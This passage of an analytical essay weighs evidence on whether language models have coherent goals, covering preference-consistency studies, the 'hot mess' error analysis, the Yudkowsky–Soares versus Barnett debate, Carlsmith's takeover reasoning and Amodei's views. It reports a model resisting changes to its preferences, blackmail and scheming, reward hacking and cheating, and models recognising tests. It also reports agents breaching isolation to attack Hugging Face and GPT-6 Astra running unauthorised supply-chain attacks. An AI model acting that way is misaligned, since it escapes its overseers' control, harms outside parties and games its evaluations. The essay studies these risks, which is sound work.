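The order of the options is a more serious problem. Even leading models sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first, and critics took this as a sign that the underlying preferences were weak. Mazeika and colleagues interpret it as the models' way of expressing indifference. If a model always says "A", averaging over both orders gives each outcome 50 per cent, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted other choices much better. This supports their treatment of the data, but a 50–50 result could also come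 from a preferential gap, like that of the person who could not compare the egg with the album. Because a forced choice hides the difference, researchers could test for a gap by slightly improving one option and seeing whether the model then reliably picks it, as an indifferent model would.

### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used improvements of this kind to test consistency. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote versions of each that ran in seven steps from worst to best. One such "ladder" might start with a government that tolerates only private worship and end with one that fully protects every faith. They had models compare each version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it picked each better version at least as often as any worse one.

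Models passed 59.5 per cent of the time on average, though they reliably ranked the statements within a ladder, picking the better of two versions of the same statement 97.3 per cent of the time. So a model might choose A over B and an improved A over A, but choose B over the improved A. This is the same kind of loop as the one with apples, bananas and cherries.

The test is strict, since picking a worse version ten times out of 20 and a better one nine times counts as a failure. Curves with no reversals still accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation, so the answers were far from random. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if its choices don't change at all as the versions improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but on average its choices hardly changed from the worst version to the best.

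Ajayi and colleagues also found no steady improvement with size. The table gives the pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every version of GPT-5.4 more consistent but GLM-4.5 less so. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89 per cent of comparisons about life and species but 39 per cent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text.

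These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because a model can rank a fixed list of outcomes fairly consistently and still apply that ranking badly to new versions of them. A utility maximiser has to apply its ranking well to the new versions too.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested language models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay £10 for a mug and £15 for a lamp, it should also estimate that they would pay £5 to swap the mug for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because they were judging a person's preferences.

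### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' stated preferences affect their behaviour. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven newer models, using questions about saving people or animals and about political policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them, so the basic result in *Utility Engineering* holds for newer models.

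They then asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The instructions described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the model had ranked that outcome in its top third, and in the other in its bottom third. Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing what was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the instructions:

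| Change to the instructions | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The models did not write noticeably better for outcomes they had said they preferred. Even when the outcome was saving 1,000 people, they wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake. They could have written better, because they did so when simply urged to try harder. The stakes did affect their writing in one case, since they wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

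This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. It is weaker evidence that the rankings never affect its behavior, because a preference could affect a model's decisions without affecting the quality of its prose. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' advice about donations followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Because of the cost, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models.

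### One character or many?

Language models can imitate many kinds of people because they are pretrained on text by and about them. Post-training then makes one persona, usually a helpful assistant, the default. An experiment on stated preferences may therefore measure that persona's preferences and reveal little about the network as a whole.

While studying political bias, Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians, and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those for Donald Trump. Changing a few words in the instructions thus gave the same model very different preferences. In the competition experiment, too, the word "world-class" affected the writing more than the model's favourite outcomes did.

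*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a network's internal state that corresponds to the Assistant, the character that models normally adopt. The internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, and researchers measure how far it lies along a direction by multiplying each number by a chosen weight and adding the results. A model's position along the Assistant direction was "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompts could push the model away from the Assistant, and it also drifted away in some ordinary conversations.

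The evidence supports the view that models can play many characters and also have a default one, which is recognisable inside the network but not firmly fixed. This weakens arguments that treat the network as an agent with a single goal. It is less reassuring about harmful behaviour, because a model could play a harmful character consistently too. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which suggests that a change of character could affect behaviour well beyond the training task.

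Training can also change stated preferences quite easily. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But the share of open-ended questions in which the model named its highest-utility option, already low, fell from 36.6 to 30 per cent. Developers who change a model's stated preferences therefore still have to check how it behaves.

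### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of mistakes capable models make. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would tend to go wrong in the same way each time. A model that was a "hot mess" would go wrong differently on each attempt. They ran the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

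error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" for the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
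|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 15, 15 | 14 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| 6, 10, 12, 16 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 14 | 93% |
| 10, 10, 10, 12 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |

The model that answers 13 and 15 is consistently too high. The model whose answers range from 6 to 16 is unpredictable, but its average is within 1 of the correct answer. The model that is nearly always right has the smallest variance, but its error-incoherence is still high because it has so little bias.

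Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. On every task, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about equally accurate, but their errors were more scattered.

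Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions and somewhat more scattered errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias shrank faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path there reliably.

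Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging several attempts at the same question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This remedy is limited, because an agent acting in the world often cannot undo its first attempt and try again.

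### Does scatter mean a lack of goals?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" in *The Hot Mess of AI* has little to do with the ordinary one, and that the paper's framing switches between the two. The researchers accepted that the word had caused confusion. An earlier abstract used "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". They also toned down the summary on their blog.

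The objection is easiest to see when a model can only pass or fail. If it fails with probability *p*, its error is *p*, its bias² is *p*² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so

error-incoherence = *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p* = 1 − *p*

On any single test of this kind, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A model that fails once in 100 attempts has an error-incoherence of 99 per cent, whether the failure was an accident or a rare attempt at sabotage.

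The measure also does not separate aimless models from models with a consistent aim very clearly. If we measure error by squared distance, a model that guesses at random on a question with four options has an error-incoherence of 50 per cent. A model that deliberately fails by picking at random among the three wrong options scores 33 per cent, because the variation among its wrong answers counts as incoherence even though its aim never changes.

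Another critic suggested instead that the questions themselves could explain the effect of long reasoning. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for several. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning, whatever goals the model had.

One of the researchers replied that a model with a hidden goal would repeatedly produce the same unwanted result, which the measure would record as bias. That is true when the goal leads to one result, but not when many different results would serve it. He also argued that companies train models to make fewer errors, not to make their remaining errors more or less consistent, and that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do.

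Hägele and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks like theirs, which they believed rewarded the right thing. They expect consistent errors to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The tests of o3's promise-keeping fit this expectation. Among copies that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, those from late in training broke their promise far more often than those from early in training. Error-incoherence, by the formula above, fell from 60 to 13 per cent, so more training made the unwanted behaviour more consistent in this case.

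### Longer tasks

Critics of the "hot mess" idea also point out that AI companies are working hard to make models stay on course for longer, and METR's measurements suggest they are succeeding. METR estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

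Tasks with many steps require a model to pursue a goal with some persistence. If every step had to go right, a model would need a failure rate of at most 0.7 per cent per step to have an even chance of completing 100 steps, and at most 0.07 per cent to have the same chance of completing 1,000. In practice, a model can make more mistakes than this if it notices and repairs them, but to do so it has to keep comparing its work with the intended result.

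Models' ability to complete longer tasks is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, who measured what failures look like rather than how often they happen. A model can complete much longer tasks than its predecessor and still be unpredictable when it fails. METR's figures also do not show that models have lasting goals of their own, because the user supplies the goal. The same model may pursue the opposite result just as persistently in the next conversation.

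A temporary goal can still give an agent the motives that writers on instrumental convergence worry about. An agent with a week of work to do has a reason to stay switched on for that week, even if its stated preferences are circular and it would adopt a different persona for the next user.

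## Inferring future systems from present ones

Critics who distrust arguments from evolution and ideal agents prefer to reason from the AI systems people already use. This is also an inference from one kind of thing to another, in this case from a present-day language model to a future system that could overpower the people in charge of it. These two have far more in common than evolution and gradient descent do, because developers will probably train the future system with similar methods on similar text. But they differ in what they can do, and much of the case for AI risk is that a system's behaviour will change once nobody can stop it. Under Bartha's test, critics have to show that the inference holds despite this difference.

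They also have to assume that training stays broadly the same. If developers switch to a very different method, the evidence from language models will lose most of its relevance, whichever side it favours.

### Could anything count against the thesis?

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to the lack of evidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the chapter on unwanted goals, they found a dialogue of about 800 words between two fictional aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real networks. They do not ask for evidence from an actual unfriendly superintelligence, but they argue that a theory of how deep learning shapes goals should have consequences for today's networks. A theory that predicts only what superintelligent machines will do is, they argue, in effect unfalsifiable. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language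 models or how easily developers would make such capable systems friendly, and then claimed that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

One reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues thought it was a mistake to insist on experiments. A weak model cannot carry out a convincing long-term deception, so the behaviour may not appear until models are much more capable. When researchers provoke it in a laboratory, sceptics call the set-up artificial. The reader is right that a logical argument can reveal a risk nobody has observed. But the argument's premises have to be true, and researchers can already study one of them, that training gives networks harmful goals.

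Another defender compared the dispute to an argument about whether a growing fire will kill a dog. The people who expect the dog to die have made testable predictions against anyone who thought the fire would go out. But neither they nor someone who expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive has made a testable prediction against the other. On this view, people who feared AI correctly predicted powerful, general systems that act on their own, when many others did not expect them. Observations can only separate two theories where they disagree, so the demand for predictions applies to both sides. Barnett and colleagues partly meet this demand by writing that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking, so a serious harm with no precedent would count against their view.

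The two sides also disagree about who predicted what. Defenders cite a 2024 experiment in which the model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences changed. They say people in the field had expected this since the 2000s, because an AI is less likely to achieve its present goals if someone replaces them. Some defenders also credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would exploit badly chosen rewards. A commenter disputed this with an example from 1998, when researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a target. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Researchers therefore knew about the problem before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI. The prediction about Claude is more impressive, because it came from a theory about goals and not from seeing earlier programs behave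 that way.

### Alien drives or human ones?

Yudkowsky and Soares list real incidents in their online material. Besides the cheating, the flattery and the scenario with a killing, they include blackmail and scheming by Claude Opus 4, antisemitic messages from xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler", and conversations that drove users to delusion and suicide. They think these cases fit a theory that AI systems have "alien drives" that mostly, but not entirely, coincide with being helpful.

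Barnett and colleagues answer that people show all six behaviours. Hitler was a person, and people blackmail, cheat and flatter. The behaviours are rare among chatbots, as extreme antisemitism is among people. Yudkowsky and Soares have also suggested making humans more intelligent, and Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts superintelligent people should accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to people.

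S.K.'s line-by-line reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, offers an example that is harder to call human. OpenAI's GPT-4o adopted a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be reassuring, because many ordinary Germans supported the Nazis. S.K. adds that a superintelligent person could not destroy humanity and rebuild civilisation alone, and would keep most human instincts. Another reader called the whole question a red herring, since any single person with superhuman power would be dangerous to everyone who wanted something different.

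As that reader noticed, the main weakness in the exchange is that calling a behaviour human or strange does not establish whether it would be safe or dangerous in a very powerful system. The label is useful only if it helps people predict what a model will do next. If a model that flatters users is playing a human character, for instance, knowledge of human flatterers should help predict its behaviour in other situations.

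Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the bizarre behaviour that people can provoke with carefully designed prompts. Barnett and colleagues are more convincing when they object that nobody has shown that a future system will mostly receive prompts designed to confuse it. S.K. replies that Grok's antisemitism apparently came from a harmless-looking instruction by an employee, who told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported.

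The cases of delusion support the narrower claim that an AI which knows what friendliness is will not necessarily act friendly. This claim does not depend on the word "alien". In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ChatGPT can explain in the abstract why encouraging a delusion is harmful, but sometimes encourages one anyway. They call this early evidence for the claim. The model resembles humans who understand reproductive fitness without pursuing it, but here the evidence comes from a language model rather than from human evolution.

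Joe Carlsmith thinks that people worried about AI often try to have such evidence both ways. Carlsmith complains, in an essay on the book's central argument, that they treat a badly behaved chatbot as a sign that alignment is hard, but do not treat the scarcity of such chatbots as a sign that it is easy. Probability theory supports him. Suppose someone gives the alien-drives theory a 50 per cent chance, and thinks that a serious incident within a year has a 90 per cent chance if the theory is true and a 60 per cent chance if it is false. Then the updated probabilities are

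- after an incident: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 60 per cent
- after a year without one: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20 per cent

Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident has to lower it after a year without one. With these numbers, a year without an incident should change the estimate more, because an incident was likely either way.

### How much friendly behaviour proves

Yudkowsky and Soares discount a model's friendly words because training produced them. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make us suspect anyone. A coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison everyone, and one could even say that most possible goals involving cookies are not generous, but we rightly ignore that suspicion without specific evidence of a plot.

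The cookie example leaves out the argument about training. Nobody had rewarded the colleague thousands of times for looking generous, and we know a lot about colleagues because their minds work much like ours. Companies also avoid releasing models that seem nasty, so every model the public uses will seem nice, whatever its motives. Friendliness in an ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence of good motives. Good behaviour in situations that neither the trainers nor the testers anticipated is stronger evidence, and Barnett and colleagues stress this kind when they point to millions of daily conversations and new tools.

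In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nice 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice, because there are many reasons to act nicely and most would not lead it to leave people a fair share of the world. In another supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to…?*, they expect an AI's rare, odd behaviour to become more important as it grows more capable. This is possible, but their comparison with a barn painter, who will not generally stay a barn painter for ever, does not explain why rare habits would grow while common ones shrink.

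*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the systems to worry about can quietly plan how to bring about results they want in the real world, and that the only known examples are humans and some groups of humans. On this view, if language models seem harmless, that shows only that they are a different kind of system. S.K. adds that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so it would gain nothing by trying, and it is unsurprising that none has tried.

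One critic of this position accepted that well-behaved chatbots are weak evidence about much stronger systems, but thought that "nearly no data" was an exaggeration. Researchers can deliberately train a present-day model to have a dangerous trait, then study how the trait arises and whether further training removes it. If people who fear AI discount the good behaviour of weak models, they must also discount the bad behaviour, and Yudkowsky and Soares's list of incidents loses most of its value as evidence about superintelligence. The list could still refute the claim that developers already know how to make models reliably nice.

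### Only one try

Engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and improving the next version. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for superintelligence because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to their goals. The methods then have to work the first time on an AI that would succeed at either if it tried.

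Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is powerful enough that nobody could easily shut it down, but it could not conquer the world or wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances and people can still observe problems and correct them. They make the same argument about genetic engineering. After many generations, enhanced people might be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have many chances to notice problems before then.

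Yudkowsky and Soares answered a related objection with a story about dragons. If people enslaved unfriendly dragons, it would not matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would eventually agree to kill their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. Language models do exist, and they became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI kept releasing them and fixing faults.

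The dragon story assumes its conclusion, that the dragons stay unfriendly no matter how much time people have to work on them. But even if capability rises gradually, the moment that worries Yudkowsky and Soares still comes. As one defender put it, people will eventually build an AI that has the option of causing enormous harm, and its behaviour when it has that option will be new. Practice on weaker systems helps only if their faults show. A model that would rebel only when it was sure that nobody was testing it and that it would win could pass through intermediate levels of capability without revealing anything, and developers might then let it help train its successors.

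Stronger systems also need to be more reliable. Suppose a model behaves well in 99.9 per cent of the situations where it could do serious damage. Over 1,000 such situations, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Developers can learn from a failure that costs money or exposes private data, but not from one that kills everyone, so reliability that would be excellent for weak systems could be disastrous for strong ones.

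Barnett and colleagues have good evidence that repeated correction removes faults that people can see and survive. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good argument that this evidence does not automatically extend to faults that people can't see or can't survive. To conclude that the first try will fail, they also need their separate claim that an AI's goals will be wrong and that even slightly wrong goals are fatal.

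### Must safe motives be human?

Carlsmith, who wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic, disputes the claim about slightly wrong goals. He finds it plausible that the motives of present and future AI systems are quite strange. He also grants that if a superintelligence pursued a slightly wrong vision of the future as hard as it could, the future would probably be worthless. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power.

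He illustrates the difference with an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. If the AI tried to fill the universe with schmonesty, the small difference could become enormous. If it only uses schmonesty to rule out actions, the way a decent person refuses to lie, it is safe as long as schmonesty and honesty agree in the situations where it could do real damage. People's concepts differ as well. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act would be dishonest, but that is no reason for someone who trusts Sally to expect Bob to cheat.

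Carlsmith uses image recognition as a precedent. Networks that identify cats do so somewhat differently from people, and they can misclassify altered pictures that no person would get wrong, but they still classify most new pictures well enough to be useful. He argues that rejecting dangerous actions is more like recognising a cat than designing the most cat-like picture possible, which would exploit every flaw in the network's concept of a cat.

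He also objects to the assumption that any ambition at all will lead an AI to attempt a takeover. He considers four things: how satisfied the AI would be with its best acceptable option, how much it wants power, how much it fears failure, and how strongly it objects to the actions a takeover would need. To put made-up numbers on this, suppose that, compared with the best acceptable option, success would be worth 10 to the AI and failure would cost it 10, while its objection to the means counts for 4 either way. If its chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worthwhile only if

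10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 4 > 0

which requires *p* to be above 70 per cent. An AI that was certain to succeed would go ahead. Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as almost free in this way, but the systems he cares about most are less powerful ones, which could help people make later systems safe. Developers can lower their chances of success by restricting what they can reach, as well as by training them to object more strongly.

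He acknowledges several difficulties. An AI told to earn money over ten years without lying might find a harmful plan that involves no lies, which writers on alignment call the "nearest unblocked neighbour" of the forbidden plan. Its objection to lying might also be too weak to stop it when the gain is large, or so strong that the AI becomes useless. His comparison with image recognition applies only if the training examples are accurate and the AI's good behaviour is not meant to mislead people.

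The first of these difficulties also weakens the comparison with cats. An image classifier does not search for pictures it will get wrong, whereas an agent that wants to earn money searches for profitable plans. Suppose the agent's concept of honesty leads it to mistake one dishonest plan in 10,000 for an honest one, and it considers 20,000 dishonest plans. It will approve about two of them, and because dishonesty often pays, one of those may be the most profitable plan it hasn't rejected. Carlsmith's argument does show that strange motives need not be fatal. But whether they are safe depends on how hard the AI searches for alternatives and how many it has, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AI systems smarter than people.

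### Amodei's middle position

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also wants to keep the warning but drop the old theory behind it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he rejects two opposite views. The first is that an AI will never do anything dangerous unless someone asks it to, because companies train it to obey, and that we should worry about it no more than we worry about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering people. Amodei answers that models have already shown deception, blackmail and obsessions that nobody wanted. The second is that training on many tasks will inevitably teach a powerful AI to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks this view mistakes a vague argument about incentives for proof, and that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often such tidy arguments turn out to be wrong.

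He objects most to the assumption that a model will pursue one narrow goal and work out everything else as a means to it. He thinks Anthropic's research on personas shows that models are psychologically far more complicated. But he still accepts a "more moderate and more robust" version of the danger, in which models acquire many unwanted behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive, on a small scale at first and perhaps eventually on a scale that threatens humanity.

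Amodei gives several examples of how this could happen. A model might learn from science fiction that AI systems rebel. It might conclude that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else. It might enjoy power for its own sake, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind.

One of Anthropic's experiments illustrates why he distrusts simple theories. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in production environments where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved the problem by instead telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments. Cheating then no longer conflicted with being good. Someone who looked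 only at which actions earned reward would probably not have predicted that changing the instructions could make so much difference.

Some critics say that such experiments entrap the model by setting up situations where bad behaviour is the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers recognise only afterwards. He is also unwilling to rely on pre-release testing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Another model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal state to make it believe that it was not being tested. He also does not expect good AI systems to reliably keep bad ones in check, because companies use similar training methods and their systems could all fail at once for the same reason.

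He proposes training a model's character instead of giving it a long list of rules. He also proposes examining its internal workings, monitoring it in use, and passing laws that make companies disclose what they find. He would support stricter laws if stronger evidence appeared.

### Replies to Amodei

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, calls Amodei's account of the pessimists a straw man. He quotes Yudkowsky, who says writers imagined a superintelligence with a single goal because that is easier to explain. A superintelligence that wanted both paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would behave the same way, since more resources would help with all of them.

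Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference. But Amodei also doubted that a model would choose all its actions purely for their consequences, and Yudkowsky's point does not address that doubt. Mowshowitz tries to address it by arguing that an AI guided by virtues or duties would usually also conclude that it is good to become more powerful. He also thinks that a model's complicated psychology is a way of coping with its limitations that will fade as those limitations do, leaving a system that in effect acts optimally. As evidence, he says that people become more like this when they are very advanced in a field.

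That is a real prediction about how capability changes a model, but the experiments on coherent goals give it only mixed support. Larger models were more consistent in some tests but not in others. Mowshowitz can reply that none of these models was advanced enough, as people often do when the evidence comes from weak systems. That may be correct, but each time someone gives this reply, the prediction becomes harder to check.

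Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, objects that Amodei reverses the burden of proof. Stewart thinks a company should have to show that its project will not destroy the world, and that waiting for proof that it will is unreasonable. He also sees a conflict between predicting superhuman AI within a few years and relying on trial and error to make it safe. This second objection is fair, because correcting faults takes time. The disagreement about proof is partly about policy. Amodei says a credible danger is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but he wants more evidence before governments impose them on companies that do not believe in the danger.

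### The incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 allow a partial test of these views. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, the main motive seems to have been to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

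In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it ran in a full simulation before the model's release, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

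Barnett and colleagues had named reward hacking as a plausible future risk, and an attack to find out how a scoring program works is closely related to it. None of the three reports describes a plot to kill people. But Barnett and colleagues had also argued that models become more controllable from one version to the next, and Astra attacked unauthorised targets more than four times as often as its predecessor. The comparison counts completed attacks, so Astra may have been more skilled but no more willing to attack, though even then correction had not kept up with ability.

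OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 fits their account of repeated correction better, because the company found a fault and didn't release the model to the public. The attack on Hugging Face is less reassuring, because OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Both failures were survivable, so Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that people learned from them and still argue that the same process would not work on a system that could defeat humanity.

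Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that AI systems would do things their makers did not want and that odd behaviour would become more important. The incidents fit this prediction, but so would almost any serious misbehaviour, and they did not specify what kind would appear or how often. Caring about how one is being scored is also not very alien. Yudkowsky suggested that the attack succeeded because training had removed useless preferences, but he offered this explanation only afterwards.

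Amodei came closest to describing the attack in advance. Six months earlier he had written that some unwanted behaviour would be coherent, persistent and destructive on a small scale, and that similar AI systems might fail together. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, whereas only about one would have joined if each had independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so. His forecast was not very risky, however, because he listed so many possible causes that a wide range of incidents would have fitted, and models had already cheated and blackmailed people in experiments. These three cases concern OpenAI's models, so they do not test his more exact goal for 2026, that Claude should almost never go against the spirit of the document that sets out its values.

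Carlsmith had observed that models that seek power or deceive people mostly do so for understandable reasons, such as completing a task, and METR's account of the Hugging Face attack is consistent with this. But he also hoped that future systems would follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do, and that most copies would help deal with the few that went wrong. The incidents weaken both hopes, because a model that does not stay within its authorised limits lacks that reliability, and more than half of the agents took part in the attack.

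A more decisive test would follow several generations of models after developers had tried to correct this behaviour. It would count all attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded, so that improvements in skill did not distort the result. Barnett and colleagues should expect attempts to become rarer, including in situations that developers had not used for the correction. If a model has only learned to hide its aims, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, attempts should become rarer mainly where it believes people are watching. Researchers can already alter that belief inside a model, so they could test whether it affects the number of attempts before any system is strong enough to cause irreversible harm.
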